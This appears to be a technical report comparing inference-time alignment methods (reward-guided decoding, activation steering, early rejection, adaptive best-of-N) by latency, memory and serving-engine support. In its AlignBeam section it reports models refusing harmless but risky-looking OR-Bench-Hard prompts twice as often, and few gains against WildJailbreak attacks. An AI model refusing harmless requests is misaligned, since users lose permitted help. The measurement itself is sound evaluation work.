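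The evidence conflicts on whether guiding each token works as well as reranking. GenARM beat best-of-16 reranking with base models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. In Rashid and colleagues' dialogue test, GPT-4 preferred PARGS to best-of-10 36% of the time, with 11% ties, although PARGS won on summaries. Reward model size may explain part of the difference, since GenARM's reward model had 7 billion parameters, while the one PARGS used for dialogue was about 20 times smaller than its base model.

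### The cost of each token

If both models keep a KV cache of the text so far, ARGS needs the following work for each token:

cost per token = one base pass + k × one reward pass

For GenARM, k is 1. Rashid and colleagues count about two arithmetic operations per parameter in each pass, which makes the added work, as a multiple of the base model's,

overhead = k × reward model parameters / base model parameters

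With k = 10, the reward model, which has about 0.3 billion parameters (not counting the embeddings), adds 4.3 times the base model's computation when it guides GPT-2 large, which has about 0.7 billion. The same reward model adds only 0.47 times the base model's computation when it guides Llama-2-7B.

These figures are counts of arithmetic operations, and the real delay can be shorter or longer. It is shorter when the server scores the ten candidates together, because they share one fetch of the reward model's weights. But the reward model here, DeBERTa-v3, reads text in both directions, so each new token changes how it represents everything before it. It therefore can't reuse a normal KV cache and has to reread the whole text for every candidate. At 1,200 tokens of text, scoring ten candidates would take at least 7 ms on an H100 for each token of each user's answer. With 100 users, that is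 at least 0.7 s per step. A reward model for this job should read from left to right, as the generator does.

The next table adds such a reward model, with 8 billion parameters, to the running example's H100. The estimates assume peak speed, as before, and full-length answers. The time for ARGS depends on whether the attention code reads the shared text once per user or once for each of the ten candidates.

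| Users being served | No guidance | GenARM | ARGS, text read once | ARGS, text read ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 ms | 9.7 ms | 9.7 ms | 10.2 ms |
| 10 | 5.3 ms | 10.6 ms | 10.6 ms | 15.6 ms |
| 100 | 10.3 ms | 20.5 ms | 31.9 ms | 81.2 ms |

On a lightly loaded server, scoring ten candidates takes about as long as scoring one. ARGS starts to slow down at about 30 users, when the reward model has to score roughly 300 texts at each step and the arithmetic takes longer than fetching the weights.

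This reward model also needs a cache as large as the generator's, so the GPU has enough memory for only 102 users instead of 292.

Using a small reward model to guide a large base model is a much better trade-off. Xu and colleagues guided a 70-billion-parameter base model with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, which adds only about 10% to the weights the hardware must fetch for each token. This closed more than 70% of the win-rate gap between the base model and a version fine-tuned with DPO.

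### Measured slowdowns

Khanov and colleagues report that ARGS with k = 10 took about 1.9 times as long as greedy decoding on OPT-2.7B, a small model from Meta. They suggest that a smaller reward model or scoring the candidates in parallel would narrow the gap.

In *Predicting Rewards Alongside Tokens*, Yuan, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured a similar slowdown of 2.07 times for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model guided by a reward model of the same size, which is about what one extra pass would add. They also timed an older method that uses other models of equal size to steer GPT-2 large away from toxic text. Generation took 1.98 times as long with one extra model and 2.97 times as long with two. GenARM can likewise combine separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, each of which adds another pass.

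Yuan and colleagues' own method, Otter, builds the reward predictor into the base model. It widens every layer with new trainable parameters, which take the original model's internal state as input but can't change it. One pass yields both the usual token probabilities and a reward signal. On the Llama model, Otter cut the running time of ARGS from 2.07 to 1.03 times that of the base model, and its memory use from 2.02 to 1.26 times. The average reward was 4.92 with Otter, 5.03 with ARGS and 3.98 without guidance.

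I doubt the slowdown would stay as low as 3% on an efficient server. Otter raises the parameter count from 6.74 to 8.51 billion, so each step has to fetch 26% more weights. It also adds 16 attention heads to the model's 32, which makes the KV cache 50% larger. Yuan and colleagues ran their tests on one A100 with Hugging Face's Transformers library, where software delays probably hid most of the added time. If memory bandwidth were the bottleneck, a 20 ms step would take 25 to 30 ms, still well below the 40 ms or so it would take with a separate reward model of equal size.

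AlignBeam, which Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) introduced in June, uses no reward model and guides only the opening of an answer. It is meant for models that have become less likely to refuse harmful requests after fine-tuning for a field such as medicine or finance. The server blends the model's probabilities with those of a small safety-trained model for the first six tokens by default, and then the original model continues alone.

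With the default setting of K = 3, the server completes three answers and returns the one a judge model rates safest, so it can't stream. On an RTX 6000 Pro GPU, this setting raised Llama-3.1-8B's time per answer from 3.3 s to 16.9 s, with answers of up to 150 tokens. A faster setting, with K = 1 and three blended tokens, takes about twice as long as the base model and keeps roughly 80% of the safety gain. It needs no judge, so the text could stream.

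Much of the 16.9 s seems to come from unoptimised code. Blending took about 30% of the time, or 5 s for 15 steps, which is 0.34 s per step. The base model alone needed about 22 ms per token, assuming its answers ran to full length. Completing and judging the three answers took another 11.7 s, about 3.5 times as long as one unguided answer, which suggests that the GPU generated them one after another.

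Guiding only the opening of a response is a promising way to limit the delay, because later tokens can arrive at normal speed. In one test, blending three tokens raised the share of harmful AdvBench requests that the Llama model refused from 30% to 93%. But the safety-trained model's caution also carries over. In the default setting, refusals on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that look risky, rose from 11% to 22%. Short openings also did little against the more elaborate attacks in WildJailbreak, where refusals rose from 13% to 20%.

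### Against the 15 ms and 80 ms limits

The table applies each slowdown to the two limits that MLPerf sets for DeepSeek-R1. The middle columns show how fast the base model would need to run on its own for the guided version to stay within each limit. The figures from Rashid and colleagues are estimates of the amount of arithmetic, and the others are measured times.

| Method and base model | Multiple of base | Base TPOT needed for 15 ms | Base TPOT needed for 80 ms | Running example, 20 ms base |
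|---|---|---|---|---|
| Otter, Llama-7B | 1.03 | 14.6 ms | 78 ms | 21 ms |
| PARGS, Llama-2-7B | 1.47 (estimate) | 10.2 ms | 54 ms | 29 ms |
| ARGS, OPT-2.7B | 1.9 | 7.9 ms | 42 ms | 38 ms |
| AlignBeam, K = 1 | About 2 | 7.5 ms | 40 ms | 40 ms |
| ARGS, Llama-7B | 2.07 | 7.2 ms | 39 ms | 41 ms |
| AlignBeam, K = 3, Llama-3.1-8B | 5.07 | 3.0 ms | 16 ms | 101 ms |
| PARGS, GPT-2 large | 5.3 (estimate) | 2.8 ms | 15 ms | 106 ms |

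The running example misses the 15 ms limit even without guidance, but it meets the 80 ms limit with every method except the last two. A reward model as large as the generator uses all of the example's own 40 ms budget. The AlignBeam figures are averages over the whole answer. With K = 1, the delay should fall mostly on the first few tokens, while with K = 3 the user sees nothing until the answer is complete.

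Xu and colleagues give no time for the unguided model, so GenARM's slowdown relative to it can't be calculated. GenARM took 57 ms per token on one RTX A6000, which meets the 80 ms limit but not the 15 ms one. That GPU needs about 18 ms just to fetch the weights of the 7-billion-parameter base model, so even the unguided model would miss the 15 ms limit. Transfer-Q, which drafts 20 more tokens after each of ten candidates before scoring them, took about 1 s per token in the same test and misses both limits.

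These tests report average times, mostly with little or no competing traffic, whereas MLPerf's limits apply to the 99th percentile on a loaded server. Without guidance, the running example's H100 can serve 186 users within 15 ms at peak speed. That number falls to 49 with GenARM and an 8-billion-parameter reward model, and to at most 37 with ARGS. The 80 ms limit is less of a problem because GenARM would run out of memory before reaching it.

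### What the serving software allows

A team can rerank answers outside the serving engine, but token-level guidance has to run inside it, after the model's forward pass and before the engine picks a token. Engines let developers add this code as a logits processor, named for the logits, or raw scores, that the server turns into probabilities.

vLLM V1, the current version, accepts logits processors only at startup, and its developers say they will consider restoring per-request ones, or best_of, only if demand is strong. According to vLLM's *Custom Logits Processors*, however, each request can still pass settings to the installed code. A chat product could therefore install one guidance processor for everyone and let each request choose its own w or turn the guidance off.

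Per-request code makes batching less efficient. The GPU produces the logits for all users as one table and can adjust the whole table in a few operations. If every request has its own function, the server must run them one by one while the whole batch waits. An earlier edition of vLLM's *Custom Logits Processors* includes a wrapper for old per-request functions that works this way, and advises rewriting any that are too slow. If each call took 0.2 ms, 100 users would add 20 ms to every step and double the running example's TPOT.

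Other engines have different rules. If the operator has enabled the feature, SGLang passes a processor the logits for the whole batch along with each request's settings, according to *Logits Processing* in NVIDIA's documentation for its Dynamo serving framework. For TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA lists a limit of one request per batch, which would make guidance impractical on a shared server.

### Running two models in step

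A reward model inside a processor has to keep track of every conversation in the batch. vLLM gives the processor each request's tokens so far and a map from the rows of the table to the requests, since the rows change order at every step. The team has to write the code that runs the reward model over the prompt when a request joins, keeps a second KV cache, and updates that cache after every token.

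vLLM notifies the processor when a request takes a place in the batch, but not when it leaves. Unless the processor checks for finished requests itself, their reward caches stay in memory until new requests take their places.

GenARM requires both models to have the same vocabulary because it multiplies their probabilities token by token. AlignBeam avoids this requirement by converting the safety model's 50 most likely tokens into text and then into the other model's tokens. For models from different families, about 12% of the safety model's tokens had no single-token equivalent, and the default version drops them. ARGS can use a reward model with a different vocabulary because it only needs a score for each piece of text, but converting the text at every step takes time.

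A second GPU helps GenARM more than ARGS, because the ARGS reward model can't start until the base model has produced its k candidates. Both of GenARM's passes depend only on the text so far, so two GPUs could run them at the same time, and each step would take as long as the slower pass plus the transfer of scores. Llama-3.1 has about 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary, so at 2 bytes per score, serving 100 users would mean transferring about 26 MB per step. Running the passes in parallel would probably require changes to vLLM's engine, because vLLM calls a logits processor only after the base model has finished its pass.

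### With speculative decoding

In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them in one parallel pass. To add guidance, the server needs reward-adjusted probabilities at every proposed position, since otherwise it would check the draft against the unguided model. With four proposed tokens, GenARM's reward model can rate all four positions in one pass, while ARGS with k = 10 has to score 40 extended texts for each user. Under speculative decoding, vLLM's current interface also gives each request one row of logits per draft token, so code that assumes one row per request would adjust the wrong rows.

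Guidance may also reduce the speedup from speculative decoding. An ordinary draft model imitates the unguided base model, so it is likely to be wrong at the tokens where the reward changes the choice, and the server then discards the rest of the draft. Reward-shifted speculative sampling tackles this mismatch by changing the draft model.

### Steering the model's activations

Activation steering is an alternative that takes less compute. It changes the model's internal state, which shifts the next-token probabilities without a separate adjustment step. A developer first finds a direction in that state corresponding to a trait, such as politeness, often by comparing the model's state on polite and rude text. During generation, the server adds a fixed vector in that direction at one or more layers.

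Steering adds very little arithmetic. In Llama-3.1-8B, the state after each layer is a list of 4,096 numbers, so steering all 32 layers takes about 131,000 additions per token, compared with about 16 billion operations for a full pass. It needs no second model or cache, so the added time should be far below a millisecond if the engine handles the additions efficiently. Custom code inside the layers can stop an engine from using its fastest routines, so latency still needs to be measured under load.

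A fixed steering vector pushes every answer the same way, even when no change is needed, and no reward model checks the result. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) mention a more flexible approach, which perturbs the model's internal state to increase a predicted reward. This requires running a reward predictor during generation, so the added computation depends on the predictor's size and how often it runs.

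## Stopping weak candidates early

Best-of-N generates every candidate in full, including those that have clearly gone wrong by the second sentence. If a reward model can detect these early, the server can stop generating them and save the remaining computation.

### Speculative Rejection

Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, start from the observation that best-of-N leaves much of the GPU's memory empty at first, because each candidate's cache grows only as the text does. Their algorithm fills that memory from the beginning:

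1. The server starts far more candidates than it could finish.
2. It generates text for all of them until memory is nearly full.
3. A reward model scores each partial answer together with the prompt.
4. The server drops the lowest-scoring fraction α of the candidates, which frees their memory.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the remaining candidates are complete, then returns the one with the highest final score.

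With a high α, the algorithm finishes quickly and in few rounds. Lowering α keeps more candidates, which tends to raise the final score but takes slightly longer. With α = 0 and N starting candidates, the algorithm is ordinary best-of-N.

Speculative Rejection searches for text with a higher reward, unlike the similarly named speculative decoding, which generates the large model's usual text faster. Sun and colleagues point out that a server could use both at once.

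In the running example, an H100 that also holds an 8-billion-parameter reward model has cache space for the prompt and about 286,000 more tokens. If the server starts 5,000 candidates, memory is full when each has 57 tokens. With α = 0.5, 2,500 candidates continue to token 114, 1,250 to token 228, and 625 to the end. The server generates about 680,000 tokens, a third of what best-of-5,000 would need, and stays within one GPU's memory.

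The user would still wait a long time. An H100 has no spare arithmetic capacity beyond about 295 sequences, so 5,000 candidates make the early steps slow. Generation would take about 14 s at the chip's peak speed, even with attention code that reads the shared prompt only once. Scoring would add about 18 s, because the reward model reprocesses every remaining answer in each round.

*Selective Regenerative Decoding* (Pu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports similar growth in scoring time for a related method on mathematics problems. With 10 candidates, scoring took 1.3 s of the 7.2 s total. With 100, it took 13.5 s of 29.8 s, more than the 11.0 s spent drafting the candidates.

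### What the 2024 experiments found

Sun and colleagues tested Speculative Rejection on 100 prompts from AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, using H100 GPUs. For plain best-of-N, one GPU could hold 120 candidates, so they counted best-of-3,840 as needing 32 GPUs. With Llama-3-8B as the generator and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral reward model, Speculative Rejection on one GPU reached a reward that best-of-N would need between 16 and 32 GPUs to match.

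They also asked GPT-4-Turbo to compare answers chosen with a different reward model. The table shows how often GPT-4-Turbo preferred each method's answers to those of best-of-120.

| Generator | Best-of-3,840 | Speculative Rejection, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 76.1% | 69.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 59.2% | 73.6% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 53.4% | 55.5% |

Adjusting for answer length raises the figures for Speculative Rejection by three to four points. The Llama-3-8B result is surprisingly high, because a method that approximates best-of-N with a large N should not beat best-of-3,840 by 14 points. With 100 prompts and no error bars, chance could explain much of the gap.

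The last row shows the smallest gain, and it matters most for a chat product, which would normally use an instruction-tuned model. Sun and colleagues explain that this model is already better aligned and writes shorter answers, so the algorithm has fewer rounds in which to reject candidates.

The software also favoured Speculative Rejection, because the researchers built an efficient inference system for it but ran best-of-N with the standard generation function in Hugging Face's Transformers library. In a test that used the generator's own probabilities as the score, Speculative Rejection on Mistral-7B took less than half as long as best-of-120 on one GPU, partly because of inefficient attention code in the library. On Llama-3-8B the two methods took about the same time, and on the Instruct version Speculative Rejection took 2.4 times as long.

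The limit of 120 candidates per GPU also depends on the software and the answer length. In the running example, 714 full-length candidates for one request would fit in memory beside the reward model even if none were rejected early. A team that already uses an efficient serving engine should therefore expect a hardware saving much smaller than 16- to 32-fold. On a shared server, other users' requests would occupy most of the memory that the algorithm is designed to fill.

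### Whether a partial score predicts the final one

Speculative Rejection depends on answers that score well partway through to score well when complete. Sun and colleagues illustrate this with a request for help stealing money from a bank account. An answer that opened with a refusal scored 2.92 partway through and 8.19 when complete. One that began to describe how hackers work scored −1.88 and then −0.50.

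For 1,000 answers to one prompt, the score at token 256 correlated substantially with the final score. Stopping every answer that scored below the eventual winner at that point would have saved 85.5% of the tokens. This figure presumably counts only tokens after the cut, unless the answers averaged about 1,800 tokens. The winner's partial score can't be known in advance, so the algorithm drops a fixed fraction of answers instead. Partial and final scores were also positively correlated across 100 AlpacaFarm prompts.

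In *TreeBoN*, Qiu, Lu and colleagues (2024) found barely any correlation between the scores of partial and full answers. They took answers of up to 192 tokens to one AlpacaFarm prompt and scored the first third of each with a 7-billion-parameter Llama reward model. Ending the partial text at a natural break, as CARDS does, helped only slightly. In other examples, scored with a different reward model, the score jumped from sentence to sentence. The score of one answer about statistical variance fell by 6.13 points when the answer introduced a formula and rose by 4.12 when it began to explain the symbols.

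A larger test also found ordinary reward models unreliable on unfinished text. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) trained seven models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters in the usual way and tested them on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The models picked the preferred answer 84 to 94% of the time when given complete answers, but only 48 to 60% of the time when given the first half of each, where guessing would give 50%.

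Other papers report much stronger correlations. Quamar and colleagues scored answers of up to 128 tokens to 50 prompts from HH-RLHF, and the correlation between partial and final scores rose from 0.51 at token 32 to 0.97 at token 96. In *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling*, Cheshmi, Khan and colleagues (2025) report correlations above 0.78 after 32 tokens and above 0.9 after 64, but they used process reward models on mathematics and predicted the score of a single reasoning step rather than a whole solution.

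### Why the results differ

The position of the cut probably explains part of the disagreement. Sun and colleagues' example had 256 tokens of text to score, while Qiu and colleagues had at most 64. Cheshmi and colleagues offer a simple model in which each token adds an independent random amount to the score. If the server cuts at token τ of an answer of L tokens, then

correlation between partial and final score = √(τ / L)

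A correlation of 0.8 therefore requires 64% of the answer. For the 400-token answer in the running example, the formula gives 0.4 at token 64 and 0.8 at token 256. The correlation for real scores can be higher or lower than the formula predicts. At one third of the answer, the formula predicts 0.58, well above what Qiu and colleagues observed.

How well the reward of a partial answer predicts its final reward also depends on the prompt. An answer to a harmful request often refuses or complies in its first sentence, and the reward depends mostly on that choice, but an explanation of variance can open in many equally good ways and go wrong much later. Sun and colleagues expect the correlation to vary between prompts and suggest adapting α to each one.

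The reward model's score for a partial answer also depends on whether the software adds an end-of-answer marker. Standard training uses only the score at the last token, which is usually this marker. If the software adds the marker to a partial answer, the model scores the text as a short complete answer. Without the marker, the software reads an output that training never adjusted, and Nikulkov found such outputs to be mostly noise.

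Some of the high correlations could also come from pooling answers to different prompts. Suppose every answer to an easy question scores about 8, both early and late, and every answer to a hard one scores about 2. Partial scores then predict final scores almost perfectly across both questions, but they don't help the server choose between two answers to the same question.

### Checking on real traffic

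A team can test offline whether partial scores predict final scores by running best-of-16 on a few hundred logged prompts and keeping every candidate. The reward model scores each candidate at several cutoffs, such as tokens 32, 64 and 128, and again at the end. For each prompt, the team calculates the rank correlation between the scores at each cutoff and the final scores, then averages it across prompts of the same type.

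The team should also look up the final reward of the candidate that led at each cut and compare it with the rewards of full best-of-16 and of a random candidate. This measures how much of the benefit remains after an early cut. Cheshmi and colleagues recommend checking on held-out data that the partial scores separate the best candidate from the rest by more than the noise.

If the correlation is too low, retraining the reward model can raise it. Nikulkov adds two penalties to the usual training, one for intermediate scores that differ from the final score and one for jumps between neighbouring tokens. For Llama 3.1 8B, this raised accuracy on half-finished answers from 51.1% to 84.7%, while accuracy on complete answers stayed at about 92.5%. The method needs no new labels and doesn't change how the reward model runs. Accuracy could be lower in production, because candidates from one generator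 may resemble each other more than the answers in a preference dataset do. *From Outcomes to Processes* (2025) also trains on partial answers, using a larger reward model as a reference to keep the scores close to human preferences.

### Reusing good beginnings

TreeBoN, by Qiu and colleagues, replaces dropped candidates with new branches from the best partial answers, whereas Speculative Rejection never replaces them. The standard form of TreeBoN starts 128 candidates and generates a quarter of the maximum length for each. It keeps the best 32, gives each four different continuations, and repeats until the answers are complete. This takes about as many generated tokens as best-of-128.

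TreeBoN avoids the ordinary reward model for partial text. It uses a version of the generator fine-tuned with DPO, which gives preferred text a higher probability than the original model does. The score of a partial answer is

sum over tokens k of (1 / k) × log(fine-tuned probability of token k / original probability of token k)

so early tokens count most. On AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 preferred TreeBoN to best-of-128 in 64% of comparisons for answers of up to 192 tokens and 62% for up to 384. With an ordinary reward model scoring the partial answers, the same tree won only 51% and 52%. Most of the improvement therefore came from better partial scores.

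The advantage shrank for longer answers, to 51% at 768 tokens with one fine-tuned model and 58% with another. A team with a DPO-trained version of its generator could also serve that model alone and stream a single answer. TreeBoN beat beam search from one such model, but a comparison with ordinary sampling would be more useful because chat products normally sample.

Qiu and colleagues also tested an early version of Speculative Rejection against best-of-16, using about the same number of generated tokens. It won 49.7% of comparisons at the shorter length and 48.8% at the longer one. The settings left little room for improvement. Dropping 30% of candidates halfway through saved only enough tokens to start with 19 candidates instead of 16, and even with perfect partial scores the method would have won only about 54% of the time.

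Pu and colleagues object that rejecting a candidate permanently discards its good opening along with its poor continuation. Their method keeps the highest-ranked candidates, discards the lowest, and rewrites the middle group from the first checkpoint at which the reward fell. It matched best-of-N's accuracy with substantially fewer generated tokens, and it outperformed Speculative Rejection when little compute was available. But it relies on the same partial scores to find the fault. With a reward model as erratic as the one in the variance example, the method might rewrite a sound answer because the answer introduced a formula.

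A server can avoid the risk by dropping candidates only when they can no longer win, as Jeong and colleagues' SpecScale does. This can't change which candidates survive a round, but it saves less work than dropping them based on a prediction.

### Early stopping without a reward model

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, propose Self-Truncation Best-of-N, which keeps the candidate that agrees best with the others. It works in three steps:

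1. The server generates N candidates until no two are identical.
2. It continues for 20 more tokens and compares the candidates after every token.
3. It keeps the candidate that came out best in the most comparisons and drops the rest.

Each comparison uses the model's hidden states, the vectors it computes for every token at every layer. For each candidate, the software averages these vectors over the tokens so far and calculates one number that summarises how the average changes from the first layer to the last. The best candidate is the one whose number is closest to the others'.

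In one example, five candidates had all diverged by token 18, so the cut came 20 tokens later, at token 38 of a 359-token answer. On two sets of difficult questions, the method took about half as long as full best-of-N. Wang and colleagues ran both in Hugging Face's library on A100 GPUs, so the saving may differ on an optimised server. They calculate that the method reduces peak cache memory by over 90% with ten or more candidates, but this leaves out the prompt and the 20 tokens between divergence and the cut. In the running example, with 16 candidates and a cut at token 38, the peak would fall by 78%, from 7,400 to about 1,600 tokens.

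With the same number of candidates, the method was about as accurate as full best-of-N on reasoning questions, though slightly less accurate on MATH problems. On AlpacaFarm, GPT-4-Turbo rated it above best-of-N with a reward model.

Agreement is a poor substitute for a reward model when the aim is to change the model's behaviour. If 14 of 16 candidates comply with a harmful request, the most typical candidate will probably comply too. Selecting by agreement can remove unusual mistakes, but it offers no way to specify a preference or rule that the base model usually ignores.

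In *Hidden States as Early Signals*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead use hidden states to predict whether a chain of reasoning will reach the right answer. They train a small two-layer network to do this on 5,000 correct and 5,000 incorrect chains. Their system, STEP, generates 64 chains for each problem and scores each chain from its current hidden state at the end of every reasoning step. When GPU memory is full, the server drops the chain with the lowest average score. At the end, the remaining chains vote on the answer, and chains with higher scores count for more.

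The timing of the cuts matters because chains in these tests can run to tens of thousands of tokens. In one measurement, decoding took 59% of the total time, and chains that the server had suspended for lack of memory spent about 40% waiting. The next table breaks down the time for an 8-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics with 64 chains. Slim-SC drops chains that resemble others, and DeepConf drops chains in which the model has low confidence.

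| Method | Waiting | Decoding |
|---|---|---|
| No early stopping | 1,526 s | 1,256 s |
| Slim-SC | 1,155 s | 983 s |
| DeepConf | 263 s | 1,406 s |
| STEP | 0 s | 1,024 s |

STEP cut total time by 63%, and nearly seven eighths of that saving came from removing the waiting. There was less waiting to remove when chains were shorter. On graduate-level science questions, STEP cut a 4-billion-parameter model's time by 12%, from 252 s without early stopping to 223 s. Short chat answers would probably benefit even less, unless the server was already suspending requests. Liang and colleagues note that open-ended writing would need a method other than voting to choose the final answer.

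### When streaming can begin

Stopping weak candidates early reduces the number of tokens the server generates, but the server still can't show any text while more than one candidate might win. The table shows several stopping schedules for best-of-16 in the running example, assuming that steps take 20 ms throughout and each round of scoring takes 0.1 s.

| Schedule | Tokens generated | First visible text |
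|---|---|---|
| No early stopping | 6,400 | 8.6 s |
| Drop half at token 64 | 3,712 | 8.7 s |
| Drop half at tokens 64, 128 and 256 | 2,336 | 8.9 s |
| Drop all but one at token 128 | 2,320 | 3.2 s |
| Drop all but one at token 64 | 1,360 | 1.9 s |

The third and fourth schedules generate almost the same number of tokens, but the user waits nearly three times as long with the third because two candidates run to the end. Speculative Rejection and TreeBoN have the same problem. Speculative Rejection has no step that reduces the set to one candidate before the answers are complete, and TreeBoN finishes with as many candidates as it started with.

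If the server drops all but one candidate at token 64, the user receives about 50 words at once after 1.9 s, and the rest streams at the normal speed. This just meets the chat product's 2 s limit but misses its 1 s target for a typical request. Self-Truncation Best-of-N could start streaming at about 1.3 s if it dropped the other candidates at token 38.

Cutting early loses much of the benefit of 16 candidates. If partial and final scores are jointly normal with correlation ρ, full best-of-16 raises the average reward by 1.77 standard deviations, and keeping only the candidate that leads at the cut raises it by ρ times that amount. The next table uses Cheshmi and colleagues' square-root formula for ρ.

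| All but one dropped at | First visible text | Correlation | Average gain in reward | Comparable to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 20 | 1.0 s | 0.22 | 0.39 | Less than best-of-2 |
| Token 64 | 1.9 s | 0.40 | 0.71 | Between best-of-2 and best-of-3 |
| Token 133 | 3.3 s | 0.58 | 1.02 | Best-of-4 |
| Token 256 | 5.7 s | 0.80 | 1.41 | Best-of-8 |
| Token 400 (no early stopping) | 8.6 s | 1.00 | 1.77 | Best-of-16 |

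If the correlation were near zero, as in Qiu and colleagues' test, the methods in the first four rows would gain almost nothing. Stopping weak candidates at token 64 could work much better than the table suggests on prompts where the opening of the response mostly determines the reward, such as harmful requests.

When a model's reasoning is hidden, the server could stop all the weak candidates before the visible answer begins. If only one chain of reasoning is left by then, early stopping delays the first visible word by little more than the time spent on scoring.

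## Deciding how many candidates to draw

Early stopping reduces the work on weak candidates, but the server still starts the same number of candidates for every prompt, and some prompts need far fewer. *When is more search useful?* (2026), a study of machine translation, generated 1,024 candidate translations of each sentence and measured how quality rose with the number considered. At 128 candidates, about 60% of the sentences had reached at least 95% of their total gain, while many others were still improving. If N is fixed and large enough for the sentences that improve slowly, most of the work on the rest is wasted.

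The best of 16 candidates is equally likely to come at any point in the order, so on average it is the eighth or ninth drawn, and the candidates after it don't improve the response. A server could draw candidates one at a time and stop when it finds a good one, but the user would have to wait for each in turn.

### Pandora's Box

*Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) treats the decision as a Pandora's Box problem, which the economist Martin Weitzman solved in the 1970s. A player faces closed boxes, each holding a prize of unknown size, and pays a fee c to open each one. The player can stop at any time and keep the best prize found. In best-of-N, opening a box means generating and scoring one more answer.

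If every box draws its prize from the same known distribution, the best strategy is to keep opening boxes until a prize reaches a threshold τ, at which the expected gain from one more box equals the fee:

average of max(prize − τ, 0) = c

The threshold stays the same however many boxes the player has opened, because the gain from the next box depends only on the best prize so far.

The threshold is easy to calculate if each reward is a percentile, meaning the share of the model's possible answers to the same prompt that would score lower. All percentiles from 0 to 1 are equally likely, so the average gain above τ is (1 − τ)² / 2, which gives

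τ = 1 − √(2c)

With a fee of 0.001, the threshold is 0.955, and the server draws about 22 candidates on average.

Jacobson and colleagues use this result to calculate the most that any stopping rule could save on this scale. Best-of-40 returns an answer at the 97.6th percentile on average. Drawing one at a time reaches the same average with a mean of 20.5 candidates, a saving of 48.75%. In the running example, however, each candidate takes about 8.6 s to generate and score, so the average wait would be about three minutes. About one request in a hundred would draw more than 92 candidates and take over 12 minutes. A server with room for all 40 candidates at once would finish best-of-40 in about 9 s.

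### Learning the threshold from the answers

A live system has to estimate the reward distribution for a new prompt from the answers it draws. Kalayci and colleagues do this one answer at a time, as does *BEACON* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025). Jacobson and colleagues describe two other methods, LAND (Oostermeijer and Jones, 2026) and AdaBoN (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2025).

| Method | What it observes | When it stops | Use for a single live request |
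|---|---|---|---|
| Kalayci and colleagues | The rewards so far for this prompt | When the best answer reaches an estimated threshold | Saves candidates, but the user waits for them one after another |
| BEACON, by Wan and colleagues | The average, spread and best of the rewards so far | When the expected gain no longer exceeds a fixed cost, or at a maximum such as 32 | Has the same problem, which drawing in batches reduces |
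| LAND | The rewards so far, plus reward distributions learned from calibration prompts | When the expected gain from another answer falls below a cost set to give a chosen average number of draws | Needs calibration data and may take many rounds |
| AdaBoN | A first batch of rewards for every prompt in a group | After a second batch, sized by dividing a shared budget among the prompts | Unsuitable: with one prompt it spends the whole budget and takes twice as long as best-of-N |

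After a minimum number of draws, the method of Kalayci and colleagues fits a curve to the rewards above the median and uses it to estimate the threshold. It deliberately sets the threshold on the high side, so it keeps drawing while it is uncertain. Since reward scales vary between prompts, it also converts each reward v into an acceptance rate, by comparing it with κ, an estimate of the 99th-percentile reward for that prompt:

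acceptance rate = 2 / (1 + exp(κ − v)), or 1 if v is above κ

An answer that scores 0.1 points below κ has an acceptance rate of 0.95, and one that scores 1 point below κ has a rate of 0.54. If all the answers to a prompt score about the same, even the early ones have a high acceptance rate, so drawing can stop quickly.

In tests on stored answers from four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the adaptive method needed 15 to 35% fewer candidates than a fixed N to reach the same acceptance rate, for targets of 0.75 and above. The reduction was larger for higher targets. When both methods used the same average number of candidates, the adaptive method achieved the higher reward in more than 54% of comparisons at most cost settings, counting each tie as half a win.

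BEACON assumes that rewards follow a normal distribution with unknown mean and spread. It first draws three candidates, then checks a precomputed table after each draw to decide whether the expected gain justifies another. It stops sooner if the best candidate scores far above the average or if all the candidates score alike. Wan and colleagues compared it with best-of-32 on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, using three language models and a 70-billion-parameter reward model. BEACON drew an average of 4 to 14.5 candidates, depending on the model, and kept 81 to 90% of the improvement in win rate that best-of-32 achieved over a single candidate.

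Wan and colleagues acknowledge that drawing one answer at a time can increase latency, and also tested drawing in batches. On mathematics problems with a Llama 3.2 model, batches of eight made BEACON 2.85 times as fast, but raised the average number of candidates from 15.8 to 19.4 and increased memory use by 65%. Drawing an average of 19.4 candidates still takes 2.4 rounds, or at least 21 s in the running example.

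A simpler rule, from *Quit While You're Ahead* (2026), draws translations in small batches and stops once the best score has been stable. But a best score that stays the same for one more batch is weak evidence for stopping, because after 16 candidates, the next four have an 80% chance of containing no new best answer, whatever the prompt.

### A second batch, if it is worth the wait

Jacobson and colleagues published a rule in November 2026 that limits the server to two batches and charges for time as well as candidates. It works as follows:

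1. The server draws N₁ candidates at once, scores them and records how long this took. The operator sets N₁ in advance from past response times.
2. The software estimates the percentile u of the best answer.
3. For each possible size N of a second batch, it calculates the expected improvement in percentile, EI(u, N).
4. It predicts how long that batch would take, based on the time for the first.
5. It finds the size with the largest difference between expected improvement and cost. If the difference is positive, the server draws the batch and returns the best answer from both. Otherwise, it returns the best answer it already has.

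The cost of a second batch is

cost = price per candidate × N + price per second × predicted seconds

The expected improvement has a simple formula because percentiles are equally likely. The best of N new answers falls below percentile t with probability t^N. Adding up 1 − t^N over all t from u to 1 gives

EI(u, N) = N / (N + 1) − u + u^(N+1) / (N + 1)

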